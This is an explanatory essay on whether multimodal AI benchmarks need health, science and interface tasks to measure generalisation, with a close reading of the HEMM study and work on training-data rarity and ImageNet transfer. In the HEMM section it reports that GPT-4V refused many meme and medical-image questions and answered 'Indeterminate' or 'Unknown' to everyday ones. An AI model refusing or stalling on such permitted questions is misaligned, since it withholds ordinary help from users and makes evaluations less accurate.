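# Whether multimodal benchmarks need health, science and human-computer-interaction tasks to measure generalisation

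## What multimodal benchmarks test and what generalisation means

A multimodal model is an AI model that processes more than one kind of data, or modality. The most common sort takes in images and text and replies in text, so a person can upload a photograph and ask a question about it. *MultiBench* (Liang, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) defines a modality as a single mode of expressing or experiencing a signal. Text, images and audio are modalities, and so are less familiar kinds of data such as the force readings from a robot's arm. Doctors also call X-ray and MRI modalities, but both produce images, so it is clearer to call them imaging methods.

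A benchmark is a shared test for comparing models. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) describe it as data and a metric that a research community has adopted as a common framework. The data represent a task, such as answering questions about images or captioning them, and the metric reduces a model's answers to one number. People tend to treat that number as evidence of a much broader ability, such as "understanding images". How well it supports that conclusion depends on which images and questions the test includes.

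### An everyday question and a specialist one

The dataset in *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015), which made visual question answering popular, pairs images with questions such as "How many slices of pizza are there?" Ten people answered each question. If *n* of them gave the same answer as the model, the model scores min(*n*/3, 1), so it gets full marks for matching three or more people and a third of a mark for matching one. Nearly nine in ten human answers are a single word.

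*PathVQA* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), a set of pathology questions made from textbook and library images, includes the question "Is gamna-gandy body also seen?" Grammatically, it is no harder than asking whether there is a dog in the picture, and the answer is again one word. But a Gamna-Gandy body is a small, iron-stained scar left by old bleeding, typically in the spleen, and someone with perfect eyesight but no training would not know what to look for.

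Specialist questions also vary within a field, so two pathology tests can demand quite different things. He and colleagues used software to turn captions into questions and then checked them by hand, but some of the questions are rather bare, such as "What are dilated and congested?" For *PathOPEN*, Naeem, Xu and colleagues (2026) had two pathologists write questions on 157 cases, chosen to challenge a doctor training in pathology. The instructions for open-ended questions called for a correct answer of at least 15 to 20 words that included the diagnostic reasoning. Five other pathologists rated these answers higher, for quality and for use of the image, than answers from a filtered part of He and colleagues' set.

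A domain is a field of use from which a benchmark takes its tasks, such as health, science or human-computer interaction (HCI). HCI here covers tasks about screens and user interfaces, such as sorting screenshots of phone apps by their design or summarising what a screen shows. A specialist domain is one whose images are rare in general web data or need trained knowledge to read. Reading pathology slides takes trained knowledge. Screenshots mostly do not require it, but older image collections largely left them out. *WorldBench* (Yin, Krishnakumar and colleagues, 2026) points out that ImageNet, long the standard collection for image recognition, gives more than 120 of its 1,000 categories to dog breeds and none to webpages, screenshots or games.

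*State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) reviewed more than 400 papers on how language models generalise and found no precise definition of a domain. Benchmark designers draw the boundaries between domains to suit their purpose.

### From single datasets to broad suites

Everyday photographs came to dominate early benchmarks largely because of one collection, *Microsoft COCO*. Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014) gathered its 328,000 images mainly from Flickr, where amateurs share photographs. They drew up a list of candidate objects from an earlier dataset, a list of frequent words, and the answers of children aged four to eight who were asked to name everything they saw indoors and outdoors. They then voted on the candidates, favouring common and useful ones, and dropped categories for which 5,000 examples would be hard to find. This left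 91 types of object that a four-year-old would recognise. The method was a sensible way to build a large collection for recognising common types of object, but it excluded rare ones.

Captioning was an early use of COCO images. Agrawal and colleagues switched to question answering because a rough grasp of the scene and statistics about which words go together were enough to produce a passable caption, and because captions are hard to mark automatically. They used 204,721 COCO images and 50,000 clip-art scenes. They asked crowdworkers for questions that would stump a smart robot but that "any human can easily answer" while looking at the picture. That instruction rules out pathology questions, whichever images are used.

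Most new question sets at the time used COCO photographs, according to *Visual Genome* (2016). The survey *Visual Question Answering* (2016) lists six early sets, five of which draw on COCO at least in part. This is largely because questions about everyday photographs are easier to collect. He and colleagues note that almost anyone can write and answer a question about a dog or a lake, whereas medical images are hard to obtain for privacy reasons and the few people able to read them have little time. In their comparison of dataset sizes, the second version of VQA has about 1.1 million questions on 204,000 images, while VQA-RAD, a radiology set written by clinicians, has 3,515 questions on 315 images. Raji and colleagues argue that supposedly general benchmarks look like "samples of convenience", assembled from whatever their builders could easily get.

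Another weakness of early datasets was that models could often answer from the question's wording alone. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (2016) countered this by pairing each question with two similar images that have different answers, so a model that ignores the image must get one of them wrong. Every model tested did significantly worse on the new version, which still used everyday photographs.

Later suites combined many datasets. Liang, Lyu and colleagues assembled 15 from six research areas, including healthcare and HCI, because work on language and vision had left other domains understudied. But healthcare and HCI got only one dataset each, and the healthcare one consists of hourly measurements and patient records, without images. Once models could hold a conversation about a picture, datasets with one-word answers looked too easy, and *Redundancy Principles for MLLMs Benchmarks* (Zhang,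 Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a new generation of benchmarks that replaced them. *When LLaVA Meets Objects* (2026) lists two examples: MME, which has 14 subtasks, and MMBench, which divides perception and reasoning into 20 finer abilities. Separate benchmarks for mathematics, medicine, satellite images and screens soon followed, and according to Zhang and colleagues, hundreds of multimodal benchmarks appear each year. In *HEMM*, Liang, Goindani and colleagues (2024) combined 30 datasets from everyday and specialist domains and found the lowest average scores in health, science and HCI.

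A benchmark can cover many tasks and still use a narrow range of images. Yin and colleagues observe that the pictures in MMBench often show a single centred object, while those in MMMU, a suite of multidisciplinary questions, and the broad suite MEGA-Bench are largely charts and diagrams. Their own benchmark starts from 2,000 visual concepts in seven domains, with one image for each. The best of 15 models answered 64.0% of its questions correctly, but the benchmark was designed to produce low scores, because the team revised every question until at least one leading model got it wrong. There is no settled way to measure the variety of images. Yin and colleagues turned images into vectors with three different vision models and measured how widely the vectors spread. On one such measure, MMBench ranked first with one vision model and fourth with another.

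Specialist tests are no longer scarce. *MMGist* (2026) lists medical diagnosis among the specialities that newer benchmarks cover, along with documents, spatial understanding and mathematics. It is still an open question whether a benchmark meant to measure general ability has to include specialist tasks.

### Three things that "generalisation" can mean

Generalisation is how far an ability shown on some tasks or data holds on different ones. Hupkes and colleagues define it similarly, roughly as carrying knowledge and strategies over from past experience to new experience. But "new" is ambiguous, because it covers at least three situations.

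The mildest form of generalisation is to new examples of the same kind. For decades, researchers tested this by splitting a dataset at random, training a model on one part and testing it on the other. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new ImageNet test set from the same source by the same procedure. Even on these new examples, the accuracy of existing models fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. They attribute the fall to slightly harder images.

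A model may also meet new kinds of image. *GRIT* (Gupta, Marten and colleagues, 2022) tested how well models handle them by keeping some image sources out of training and scoring those sources separately. In its question-answering test, 3,624 of 21,166 questions concern images from such sources. Most of the unfamiliar sources are other photographs of ordinary objects and rooms, so the change is modest, much smaller than the change from everyday photographs to images of stained spleen tissue.

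Generalisation can also mean handling new tasks. Gupta and colleagues write that we expect a person who understands the concept "sheep" to name a sheep, point to it, trace its outline, pick one out of a flock and answer simple questions about it. A model might name the sheep in a photograph very well but be unable to trace its outline in the same photograph.

If *x* is the input (image and question) and *y* is the correct answer, the data follow a distribution p(*x*, *y*) = p(*x*) · p(*y*|*x*), where p(*x*) describes which inputs occur and p(*y*|*x*) describes which answer goes with each. When a test uses new examples of the same kind as the training data, both factors stay the same. When it uses new kinds of image, p(*x*) changes while p(*y*|*x*) can stay the same, which Hupkes and colleagues call covariate shift. A new task usually changes p(*y*|*x*) as well.

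Adding domains to a benchmark tests generalisation to new kinds of image. It does not test generalisation to new examples of the same kind, which requires new questions within a domain the benchmark already covers. It tests generalisation to new tasks only incidentally, because a new domain often brings an unfamiliar task, such as sorting app screens by design. A low score then does not show whether the image or the task caused the difficulty. A cleaner test would use the same task for photographs and screenshots.

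All of this assumes that the domain is new to the model. Gupta and colleagues could enforce that in one track of their competition because they fixed the list of permitted training data. For large models the training data are often secret, and Hupkes and colleagues warn that this makes it hard to tell whether a success reflects generalisation. The images in He and colleagues' pathology set, for example, come from textbooks and digital libraries that anyone can find online, so a model trained on much of the web may well have seen them with their captions. A high score on that set shows that the model can answer its questions, but not that an ability learned on photographs has carried over to tissue.

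### Level and ranking

In each domain, a benchmark measures a model's level, meaning how well it scores, and its ranking among other models. The two can be completely independent, as invented scores for five models show.

| Model | Everyday photographs | Pathology slides | Phone screens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 50 | 47 |
| B | 87 | 48 | 51 |
| C | 84 | 43 | 41 |
| D | 80 | 41 | 35 |
| E | 76 | 35 | 43 |
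| Average | 83.4 | 43.4 | 43.4 |

Model A scores 90 on photographs and 50 on slides, and the average also drops by 40 points, which a hospital would want to know. However, the models rank in the same order on both, so someone who only wants to pick the best of the five learns nothing new from the slides. On phone screens the average is the same as on slides, but B overtakes A and E rises from last place to third.

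Rank correlation expresses this in one number, from 1 (the same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (the reverse order). The usual version is Spearman's. For each model, take the difference *d* between its places on the two tests, square it, and add up the squares over all *n* models. When there are no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

Between photographs and slides, every *d* is 0, so ρ = 1. Between photographs and screens, models A to D each move by one place and E moves by two. The squared differences add up to 8, so ρ = 1 − 48/120 = 0.6. The formula uses only the ranks, not the size of the scores, so a high rank correlation is no evidence that models perform well in a domain.

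Real data also show scores falling while rankings stay nearly the same. On the ImageNet test rebuilt by Recht and colleagues, AlexNet, an early neural network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0% but stayed in 64th place. The leading model slipped to third, but it had been within half a point of the model that overtook it. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) concludes that ImageNet scores do not reliably transfer to other image-classification tests, but that rankings support a more modest inference that does hold. Rankings also take fewer questions to establish. Zhang and colleagues found that, in most of the multimodal benchmarks they examined, about half the questions were enough to reproduce the order of the models almost exactly, while predicting the scores with similar confidence took over 90%.

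Rank correlations also need caution, because chance decides much of the order when models have similar scores. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) therefore leaves out four benchmarks on which the top model barely beat the median one. It also compares its rankings with those of HELM, an earlier evaluation project, on benchmarks the two share. The average correlation was 0.74 on ten of these and 0.25 on four others, where the answer format mattered. The comparison rests on only three shared models, so without ties ρ can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1 on each benchmark. Still, two teams running the same benchmark can rank the models differently, so a correlation of 0.7 between two domains need not mean that they test different abilities.

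Researchers disagree about what specialist tasks add to a general benchmark. Some think it needs tasks from health, science and human-computer interaction, because scores on everyday photographs overstate how widely a model's ability generalises. Others think these tasks mostly duplicate existing tests, since the same models tend to score highest on both. A third group thinks a few tasks per field are too few to measure ability in that field, so a domain such as medicine needs its own in-depth test.

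## The study that found health, science and interface tasks hardest

The idea that general benchmarks need specialist tasks comes in large part from HEMM, the Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal Models, which Liang and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in December 2024. The 11 models they tested did worst in health, science and human-computer interaction, three of the benchmark's five domains, so the team concluded that researchers should evaluate models on diverse inputs and tasks "to get a better measure of generalization performance". The gap to the other two domains is large, but its size depends on the scoring method and a handful of datasets more than the five domain averages suggest.

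### Thirty datasets in five domains

Nearly half of HEMM's 30 datasets are in its multimedia domain, which roughly matches the common use cases of early benchmarks but is broader. VQA, Visual Genome, GQA and OK-VQA contain questions about photographs, and OK-VQA's questions require outside knowledge. NoCaps and Flickr30K require captions. VCR has multiple-choice questions about film stills, and in MM-IMDb a model has to name a film's genres from its poster and plot. In Winoground, NLVR, NLVR2 and IRFL, the model judges whether a sentence or simile fits a picture. NLVR's pictures are randomly generated arrangements of objects rather than photographs. The last two datasets, MagicBrush and LNCOCO, require a model to edit or create an image. Only one of the 11 models could do that, so the averages cover only the other 28 datasets.

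The affect domain concerns emotion and humour. It has New Yorker cartoons, three sets of memes (Hateful Memes, MemeCap and Memotion) and FER-2013, a set of facial expressions. Science has five datasets:

- ScienceQA has multiple-choice questions with pictures and lecture notes.
- RESISC45 and UC Merced Land Use are collections of aerial and satellite images to sort by type of land.
- iNaturalist has photographs of plants and animals to identify by species.
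- DECIMER has hand-drawn molecules to transcribe into SMILES, a notation that writes a molecule as a line of text.

The health datasets are PathVQA and OpenPath, which use pathology images; VQA-RAD, which uses radiology images; and SLAKE, which pairs medical images with questions and answers by physicians. Human-computer interaction has only two datasets. In Enrico, a model sorts screenshots of phone apps into 20 design topics, and in Screen2Words, it describes a phone screen in a sentence.

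Liang and colleagues also labelled each dataset by the skills it requires. The labels record whether a task needs outside knowledge, how much reasoning it takes, and whether a model must match fine details or only grasp the whole image. Another label describes how image and text relate. The relation is "redundancy" when both carry the same information, "uniqueness" when only one carries it, and "synergy" when the meaning arises from the combination, as in a sarcastic meme. A separate set of labels covers information flow, which may involve querying an image, translating between image and text, fusing the two into one judgement, or editing.

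Some of these labels are doubtful. Students with some knowledge of machine learning labelled samples in pairs and often disagreed. Their agreement on the relation between image and text ranged from −0.04 to 0.46 across ten batches, where 1 is complete agreement. GPT-4V, OpenAI's multimodal model of the time, then labelled the datasets too, and the researchers settled the remaining cases themselves. But their main table lists the two captioning sets under redundancy, while their appendix lists them under uniqueness. The annotators answered no questions about domains, so the division into five is the researchers' own. Their description of multimedia includes MemeCap and Memotion, but their table puts both in affect.

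Nine of the models were openly available and had between 1.6 and 14 billion parameters. The other two were GPT-4V and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision. Both had query limits, so the main results use 100 random samples from each dataset, or 2,800 in all. The HCI average is therefore based on 200 screenshots.

### From an answer to a score

The models answered in free text, and often messily, so Liang and colleagues needed a way to compare an answer with a reference answer worded differently. They used BARTScore, a measure that Yuan, Neubig and Liu (2021), in *BARTScore*, built on a language model called BART. BART receives the reference answer as input, and the score is the average log probability that it then assigns to each piece of the model's answer. For a reference *r* and an answer *c* of *m* tokens (words or parts of words), *Toward Human-Like Evaluation for Natural Language Generation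 with Error Analysis* (2022) gives the formula as

BARTScore(*r*, *c*) = (1/*m*) Σ log p(*c*ₜ | *c*₁, …, *c*ₜ₋₁, *r*).

Scores are logarithms of probabilities, so they are negative, and a score nearer zero is better. In one example from HEMM, the reference caption describes a painting of five cellos on a green background, and a model wrote that a row of violins was hanging on a wall. BART would assign that sentence a higher probability than a caption about a dog, so the model gets partial credit.

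Raw scores of this kind vary a great deal with the length and type of answer, so Liang and colleagues rescaled them for each dataset. The worst of the tested models gets 0. The top of the scale, 1 or 100%, is the score of the reference answer against itself:

scaled score = (*B* − *B*worst) / (*B*reference − *B*worst).

This does not change the order of the models on a dataset, but it makes comparisons between datasets unreliable. Suppose the models average −4 on each of two datasets, and the reference scores −1 against itself on both. If the worst model scores −6 on the first dataset, the scaled average is 2/5, or 0.40. If the worst model scores −4.5 on the second, the scaled average is 0.5/3.5, or 0.14. The second dataset looks almost three times as hard because no model did very badly on it, even though the average BARTScore is the same on both. In HEMM, two weak models, OpenFlamingo and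 Emu, came last on many datasets and so set the zero point there.

A scaled score is also not the share of questions answered correctly. The models averaged a scaled score of 0.49 on Winoground, but this does not mean that they did no better than a model that always answered "yes". Such a model would be right half the time, because the picture and sentence match in exactly half the cases.

Liang and colleagues credit the scaling to *WebQA* (2021), a set of questions answered from web text and images. *WebQA* divided by the reference's own score but did not subtract the worst model's. It used BARTScore only to judge fluency and added a separate keyword check for accuracy, because its team thought no language-based measure of this type could judge visual details accurately. HEMM's averages include no separate check on accuracy.

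Yuan and colleagues tested BARTScore on translations, summaries and sentences generated from data, and it beat the leading alternatives in 16 of 22 settings. They did not test it on chemical notation or on the one-word answers that many of HEMM's datasets call for. In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) deliberately damaged good texts and checked whether the scores fell. The version of BARTScore that HEMM describes failed to detect texts that had been cut short, and every version failed to detect repetition.

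There is also some doubt about which version HEMM used. The code in the project's repository puts the model's answer first and the reference second. Taken literally, this order would measure how probable the reference is given the answer, which should penalise a long reply containing the right word less than the reverse order would.

### The averages

The main results cover all 11 models. An appendix repeats the analysis without GPT-4V and Gemini. Leaving them out let the team use the full test sets for most datasets.

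| Domain | Datasets scored | 11 models, 100 samples per dataset | 9 models, mostly full test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multimedia | 12 | 31.30 | 29.27 |
| Affect | 5 | 30.35 | 22.63 |
| Health | 4 | 20.24 | 15.51 |
| Science | 5 | 19.83 | 14.23 |
| HCI | 2 | 15.70 | 12.49 |

The order of the domains is the same in both runs. Liang and colleagues compared pairs of domains using paired t-tests on the 11 models' average scores. The models scored significantly higher in multimedia and in affect than in health, science or HCI (p < 0.005 for each comparison). Their HCI scores were not significantly lower than their science (p = 0.21) or health (p = 0.10) scores, so the order of the three lowest domains is uncertain.

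The observations in the test are models, so the p-values support only the claim that models of this kind tend to do worse on these particular datasets. The test does not vary the datasets, so it cannot show whether the models would also do worse on four other health datasets or two other HCI datasets. This is a serious limit because only two datasets represent all of HCI.

In the main run, the lowest scores on individual datasets were 0.07 on DECIMER, 0.08 on iNaturalist, 0.12 on Enrico and 0.15 on PathVQA. The highest were 0.58 on IRFL, 0.50 on NLVR and 0.49 on Winoground. All four low scores fell in the nine-model run, where the PathVQA score was 0.06.

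Memes are harder to place because Liang and colleagues print two values for each of two meme sets: 0.32 and 0.14 for MemeCap, and 0.38 and 0.21 for Memotion. For MemeCap, 0.14 is almost certainly right. In the appendix, nine of the 11 models averaged 0.12 on it. For all 11 to average 0.32, the other two, GPT-4V and Gemini, would have needed to average about 1.2, and the scale stops at 1. For an overall average of 0.14, they would have needed to average only 0.23. This is not quite a proof, because the two runs used different numbers of questions. The appendix has no figure for Memotion, but 0.21 is more likely to be right because it appears in the same sentence as the 0.14.

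If the lower values are right, memes were about as hard as medical images, which the affect average doesn't show. The other three affect datasets would have to average roughly 39 to bring the domain up to 30.35. Affect also nearly ties with multimedia, but it is almost seven points behind in the nine-model run. Gemini and GPT-4V probably account for much of that change, since large models did best on tasks that combine image and text, as memes do.

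### How much rests on a few datasets

The five science datasets average 19.83, so their scores total about 99. DECIMER and iNaturalist contribute only 15 of those points. Without them, ScienceQA and the two land-use sets average about 28. The gap between science and multimedia then shrinks from 11.5 points to just over three, so DECIMER and iNaturalist seem to explain most of it.

Dropping DECIMER and iNaturalist makes less difference in the nine-model run. The three remaining science datasets average 20.05 there, still nine points below multimedia's 29.27, so only about 40% of the gap closes. This calculation is safer than the one from the main run, where the averages are slightly inconsistent. In the main run, weighting each domain's average by its number of datasets gives an overall mean of 26.4, but weighting the averages for tasks that do and do not need outside knowledge in the same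 way gives 27.0. In the nine-model run, both methods give 22.2. The mismatch may come from GPT-4V's missing results on three datasets.

Health's low average depends less on its worst dataset, PathVQA. Without it, the average rises from 20.2 to about 22 in the main run and from 15.5 to 18.7 in the nine-model run, still more than ten points below multimedia. Liang and colleagues do not report separate scores for VQA-RAD, SLAKE and OpenPath, so one of them may be much easier than the others.

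High-scoring datasets have a similar effect. IRFL, NLVR and Winoground raise the multimedia average, which drops to about 24 in both runs without them. In the nine-model run, removing them reduces multimedia's lead over health from 13.8 points to 8.5. The domain gap remains after all of these changes, but its size depends heavily on which datasets are included, as does any ranking of models based on such averages.

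### What else differs between the domains

HEMM's domains differ in their images, but also in the knowledge they require, the form of the answers and how models responded to the instructions. Any of these differences could lower a score, and they could also make the questions harder for people as well as models.

Outside knowledge is the most obvious possible explanation for the low scores. Datasets that need it averaged 23.51 and those that do not averaged 29.62, a significant difference. But 7 of the 12 scored datasets that need it are in health or science, and only one, OK-VQA, is in multimedia. All four health datasets need it, so HEMM cannot show whether a model failed on a pathology slide because the image was unfamiliar or because the model lacked medical knowledge. Knowledge cannot be the whole explanation, because the two HCI datasets have the lowest average of all and, by HEMM's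 labels, need none. Four of the five affect datasets do need it, yet affect did well in the main run.

The form of the answer varies just as much. The three highest-scoring datasets all have yes-or-no or true-or-false answers. HEMM made two of them easier than the originals because some models could handle only one image at a time. Winoground normally requires matching two images with two captions, which HEMM splits into four yes-or-no questions. IRFL's similes come with four images each, but HEMM presents one at a time.

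iNaturalist is at the other end, since its models had to produce a scientific name with no options to choose from, because the dataset covers some 5,000 species. DECIMER requires an entire line of notation, called a SMILES string. One molecule can have several valid strings, and BARTScore compares the strings, so even a correct transcription can lose marks. Liang and colleagues print one failure in which GPT-4V's string has an oxygen atom where the reference has a nitrogen. The rest of the molecule is right, but the string lists the atoms in a different order. A chemist would call that wrong but close, and it is unclear how BARTScore would treat it.

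Enrico does provide options, but some overlap. One screen has a field where users enter a postcode to find their television provider. The reference answer is "search", while GPT-4V chose "form", which is also on the list and seems a fair description. InstructBLIP, one of the open models, did not choose from the list and wrote that the screen asks the user to select a provider. That is a sensible description of the screenshot but is marked wrong as a classification, so a low score here partly reflects how well a model follows instructions. HEMM's own instructions for PathVQA also mistakenly describe the image as a radiology image, which could affect the results.

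Captioning allows the closest comparison of domains on the same task, since HEMM includes captions for photographs and one-sentence descriptions of screens. Liang and colleagues do not print these scores side by side, but readers can reconstruct them from the averages for the nine-model run. The two HCI datasets, Enrico and Screen2Words, average 12.49. Enrico scored 8, so Screen2Words scored about 17. The four datasets that involve translating an image into text average 16.72. Removing Screen2Words and DECIMER leaves an average of about 22.4 for the two sets of photographs.

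On roughly the same task, screens scored five or six points below photographs, while the HCI average is nearly 17 points below the multimedia average. The exact size of the smaller gap deserves little weight, because the three datasets' instructions are worded differently and the worst-model scaling affects each dataset separately. Still, the comparison suggests that much of HCI's low average comes from its tasks, particularly Enrico, and less from screens being unfamiliar.

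Refusals are a smaller problem. GPT-4V declined to answer many questions about memes and medical images, apparently because of its safety training. Liang and colleagues therefore left out its results on Hateful Memes, Memotion and OpenPath, but kept those on SLAKE, where it also refused questions. GPT-4V is one of 11 models and SLAKE one of four health datasets, so its SLAKE score could change the health average by at most 2.3 points. The nine-model run, which does not include GPT-4V, shows an even wider gap between multimedia and health.

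GPT-4V's cautious answers also lowered its scores on everyday images, where it sometimes replied "Indeterminate" or "Unknown" to questions from VQA and GQA. Its overall average of 0.40 was slightly below those of InstructBLIP and BLIP-2, two open models with 4 and 12 billion parameters.

### A check against human preferences

To see whether BARTScore agreed with human judgement, five of the researchers each compared 200 pairs of answers from different models, without knowing which model had written which answer. They used these 1,000 comparisons to calculate an Elo rating for each model. In this system, also used in chess, a win earns more points against a stronger opponent. Gemini came first with 1,074, followed by GPT-4V (1,057), BLIP-2 (1,033) and InstructBLIP (1,032). The same four models have the highest average BARTScores, though in a different order, and Emu and OpenFlamingo come last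 on both lists. Across all 11 models, the rank correlation between the two lists is 0.85.

That is good evidence that BARTScore can tell strong models from weak ones overall. It doesn't show that BARTScore can do so in the specialist domains, because the researchers were told to record a tie whenever judging the answers took domain knowledge, as with the health datasets. The check also compares models with one another, so it cannot confirm that a score of 20 in health reflects worse answers than a score of 31 in multimedia.

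### Models from 2023 and early 2024

HEMM's scores are out of date. They cover a November 2023 version of GPT-4V, a February 2024 version of Gemini, and open models that are small and weak by today's standards. The repository lists a leaderboard as "coming soon", so HEMM has no published scores for later models. Some of its datasets remain in use with simpler marking, and they are still not easy. On one of them, VQA-RAD, Claude Fable 5 scored 45.8% in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026), the best result of the four models tested.

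## The case for including specialist domains

HEMM's averages were low in health, science and HCI but do not explain why. Researchers who want specialist domains in general benchmarks attribute the low scores to training data. Multimodal models learn mostly from captioned web images, which include many photographs of dogs and very few of liver tissue. Many general benchmarks also take their images from the web, so they rarely test the kinds of images that were scarce in training. A model could therefore improve on these benchmarks without getting better at reading pathology slides.

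The evidence for this account is uneven. There is strong evidence that models do worse on whatever is rare in their training data. There is also good evidence, though from only a few datasets, that older image classifiers' progress on web photographs did not carry over to other images. The evidence is much thinner for today's general models.

### Rare concepts in the training data

*No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) is the main work on rarity. It counts how often 4,029 concepts appear in five collections of captioned web images, the largest with 400 million image-caption pairs. The concepts came from 27 existing tests and were mostly class names, such as "goldfish", or nouns from captions. A pair counted only if the word appeared in the caption and image-tagging software also found the concept in the picture, so a picture of a goldfish captioned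 "my new flat" would not count.

They compared these counts with the performance of 24 image generators and ten versions of CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. The models had no extra training for the tests, which researchers call a zero-shot setting. CLIP's accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the count:

accuracy ≈ *a* + *b* · log₁₀(count).

Each further gain of *b* points therefore takes ten times as many examples. The largest CLIP model in the study averaged 58.9% on concepts with 1 to 10 matching pairs and 76.7% on those with 1,000 to 10,000, or about six points per tenfold increase. A smaller model, trained on three million pairs, averaged 13.9% and 44.3% on the same two groups, or about ten points per tenfold increase.

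Models might do better on common concepts only because their training data contain near-copies of the test images. To check this, Udandarao and colleagues repeated the analysis on a model whose training data lacked the 50 million images most similar to test images. Its accuracy was much lower, but it still did better on more common concepts.

They also found that web collections tend to lack the same concepts. Correlations between the concept counts of four collections ranged from 0.63 to 0.97, although separate teams had gathered and filtered the data differently. Over two-thirds of the concepts in each collection were very rare relative to its size. A team that builds a new training set or benchmark from the web will probably reproduce these gaps without intending to.

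However, none of the 27 tests uses medical images or screenshots, and only one of the classification tests uses satellite images. The rare concepts include many bird species and aircraft models. The findings for rare bird species plausibly extend to stained biopsies, but the study did not test this. The counts of matching pairs are also rough for the rarest concepts. The largest CLIP model scored 60.4% on concepts with no matching pairs, slightly more than on those with 1 to 10. The team left the zero counts out of its main analysis because the search may have missed some examples.

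The same study also found evidence against the strongest version of the argument. The team collected 130,000 new images of 290 of the rarest concepts and tested 40 CLIP models on them. All the models scored lower than they did on ImageNet. One fell from 72.7% to 46.6%, and one of the best fell from 83.4% to 71.9%. Some of that drop may reflect harder questions, since few people could tell an Airbus A310 from other airliners. But among the larger models, each extra point on ImageNet came with about 1.6 extra points on the rare concepts, so progress on ImageNet carried over to rare concepts and the gap was closing.

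The frequency of a class in the training data also matters in models that can hold a conversation. In *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?*, Zhang, Unell and colleagues (2024) studied LLaVA-1.5-7B, which connects a CLIP image encoder to a language model. Its training data are public, so they could count how often each ImageNet class appears there. LLaVA correctly named 82.7% of images in classes with more than 10,000 occurrences and 3.0% in classes with fewer than 10. The rank correlation between frequency and accuracy was 0.76.

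LLaVA had the visual information to tell the classes apart but had not learned to connect it to their names. It named only 22.8% of ImageNet images correctly overall, while a simple classifier trained on its internal features got 77.1% right. When Zhang, Unell and colleagues trained LLaVA further on ImageNet, its accuracy rose to 85.7% and the link between accuracy and class frequency disappeared. This is better evidence of cause than a correlation, because adding the missing data removed the gap. It also means that a gap of this kind can be temporary, since a developer can close it by adding data.

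### Six datasets from outside the web

Scarcity alone does not show that web-based tests are misleading. A general benchmark could leave out biopsies and still rank models correctly if every improvement on web photographs also improved performance on biopsies. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) tested this kind of transfer for image classifiers in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*

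The researchers took 19 neural-network architectures already trained on ImageNet, from AlexNet (2012) to ConvNext (2022), with ImageNet accuracies between 56.5% and 83.4%. They then fine-tuned (further trained) each one separately on six datasets. For every combination of architecture and dataset, they tried many training settings so that no architecture would perform worse because of badly chosen settings.

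The six datasets had to meet three conditions: the images were not scraped from the web, experts designed the task for a real application, and other people's strong results were available for comparison. Four came from Kaggle, a website where teams compete to build the most accurate model. Of the other two, one contains wildlife photographs from motion-triggered cameras and the other contains satellite images of land use.

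Across all 19 architectures, models that scored higher on ImageNet tended to do better on the new datasets, largely because the oldest and smallest models did badly on everything. Among the 14 that scored above 70% on ImageNet, the relationship mostly disappeared. EfficientNet B4 (2019) scored ten points higher than the much older VGG-16 on ImageNet but did worse on four of the six new datasets.

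The table gives the slope and correlation for those 14 models. Fang and colleagues put all measures on a scale of 0 to 100, so a slope of 0.29 means a model ten points better on ImageNet tends to score 2.9 points higher. The last two columns give rank correlations for all 19 models, one with ImageNet and one with the average of the other five datasets.

| Dataset and task | Slope | Correlation | Rank correlation with ImageNet | Rank correlation with other five |
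|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech Camera Traps: name the animal | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.58 | 0.93 |
| APTOS 2019: grade diabetic eye disease | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Human Protein Atlas: label proteins in microscope images | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| SIIM-ISIC: detect melanoma in photographs of skin | 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Cassava: diagnose leaf disease | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| EuroSAT: classify land use from satellite images | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.38 |

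Fourteen models are not many for estimating a slope, and the largest slope, for the protein images, depends heavily on one model. DeiT-tiny, a small network near the bottom of the ImageNet range, scored only 57.8 on these images, about nine points below the average. Recalculating from the published scores without it lowers the slope from 0.29 to about 0.01. DeiT-tiny is also one of three vision transformers, a newer type of network, in the group. All three did badly on the protein images, and leaving them all out gives a slope of about 0.12. The protein result is therefore weak evidence that progress carried over, and similar caution applies to the other slopes.

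The last two columns are the best evidence for adding such datasets to a benchmark. On camera traps, eye disease and cassava, a model's average on the other five datasets predicted its rank much better than its ImageNet score did. Fang and colleagues also found that, on every dataset except EuroSAT, this average significantly explained differences between models that ImageNet accuracy did not. ImageNet accuracy added to what the average explained on only two datasets, eye disease and melanoma. The six datasets therefore share information about model quality that ImageNet accuracy does not capture, even though leaves, retinas and wild animals have little in common.

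### Ruling out a ceiling

A flat line can also mean that a test is too easy. Almost any modern network can read handwritten digits nearly perfectly, so a better network can hardly score higher. Fang and colleagues therefore wanted datasets on which other people had achieved strong results. If those people scored higher by other means, the new architectures had room to improve but didn't.

The check was most thorough on diabetic eye disease, where the score is quadratic weighted kappa. This measures agreement with clinicians' grades, penalises large errors more than small ones and equals 1 for perfect agreement. The winning Kaggle team scored 0.936 by combining several models and using additional data, among other changes. One of its models scored 0.927 on its own.

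Fang and colleagues submitted their own models to the same competition. Varying the colours and geometry of the training images more strongly alone raised the score of ResNet-50, a standard network from 2015, by about 0.03. With this change, larger images and more training data, ResNet-50 reached 0.896, while the deeper ResNet-152, which is better on ImageNet, reached 0.890. Scores could therefore be improved, but not by switching to a better ImageNet architecture.

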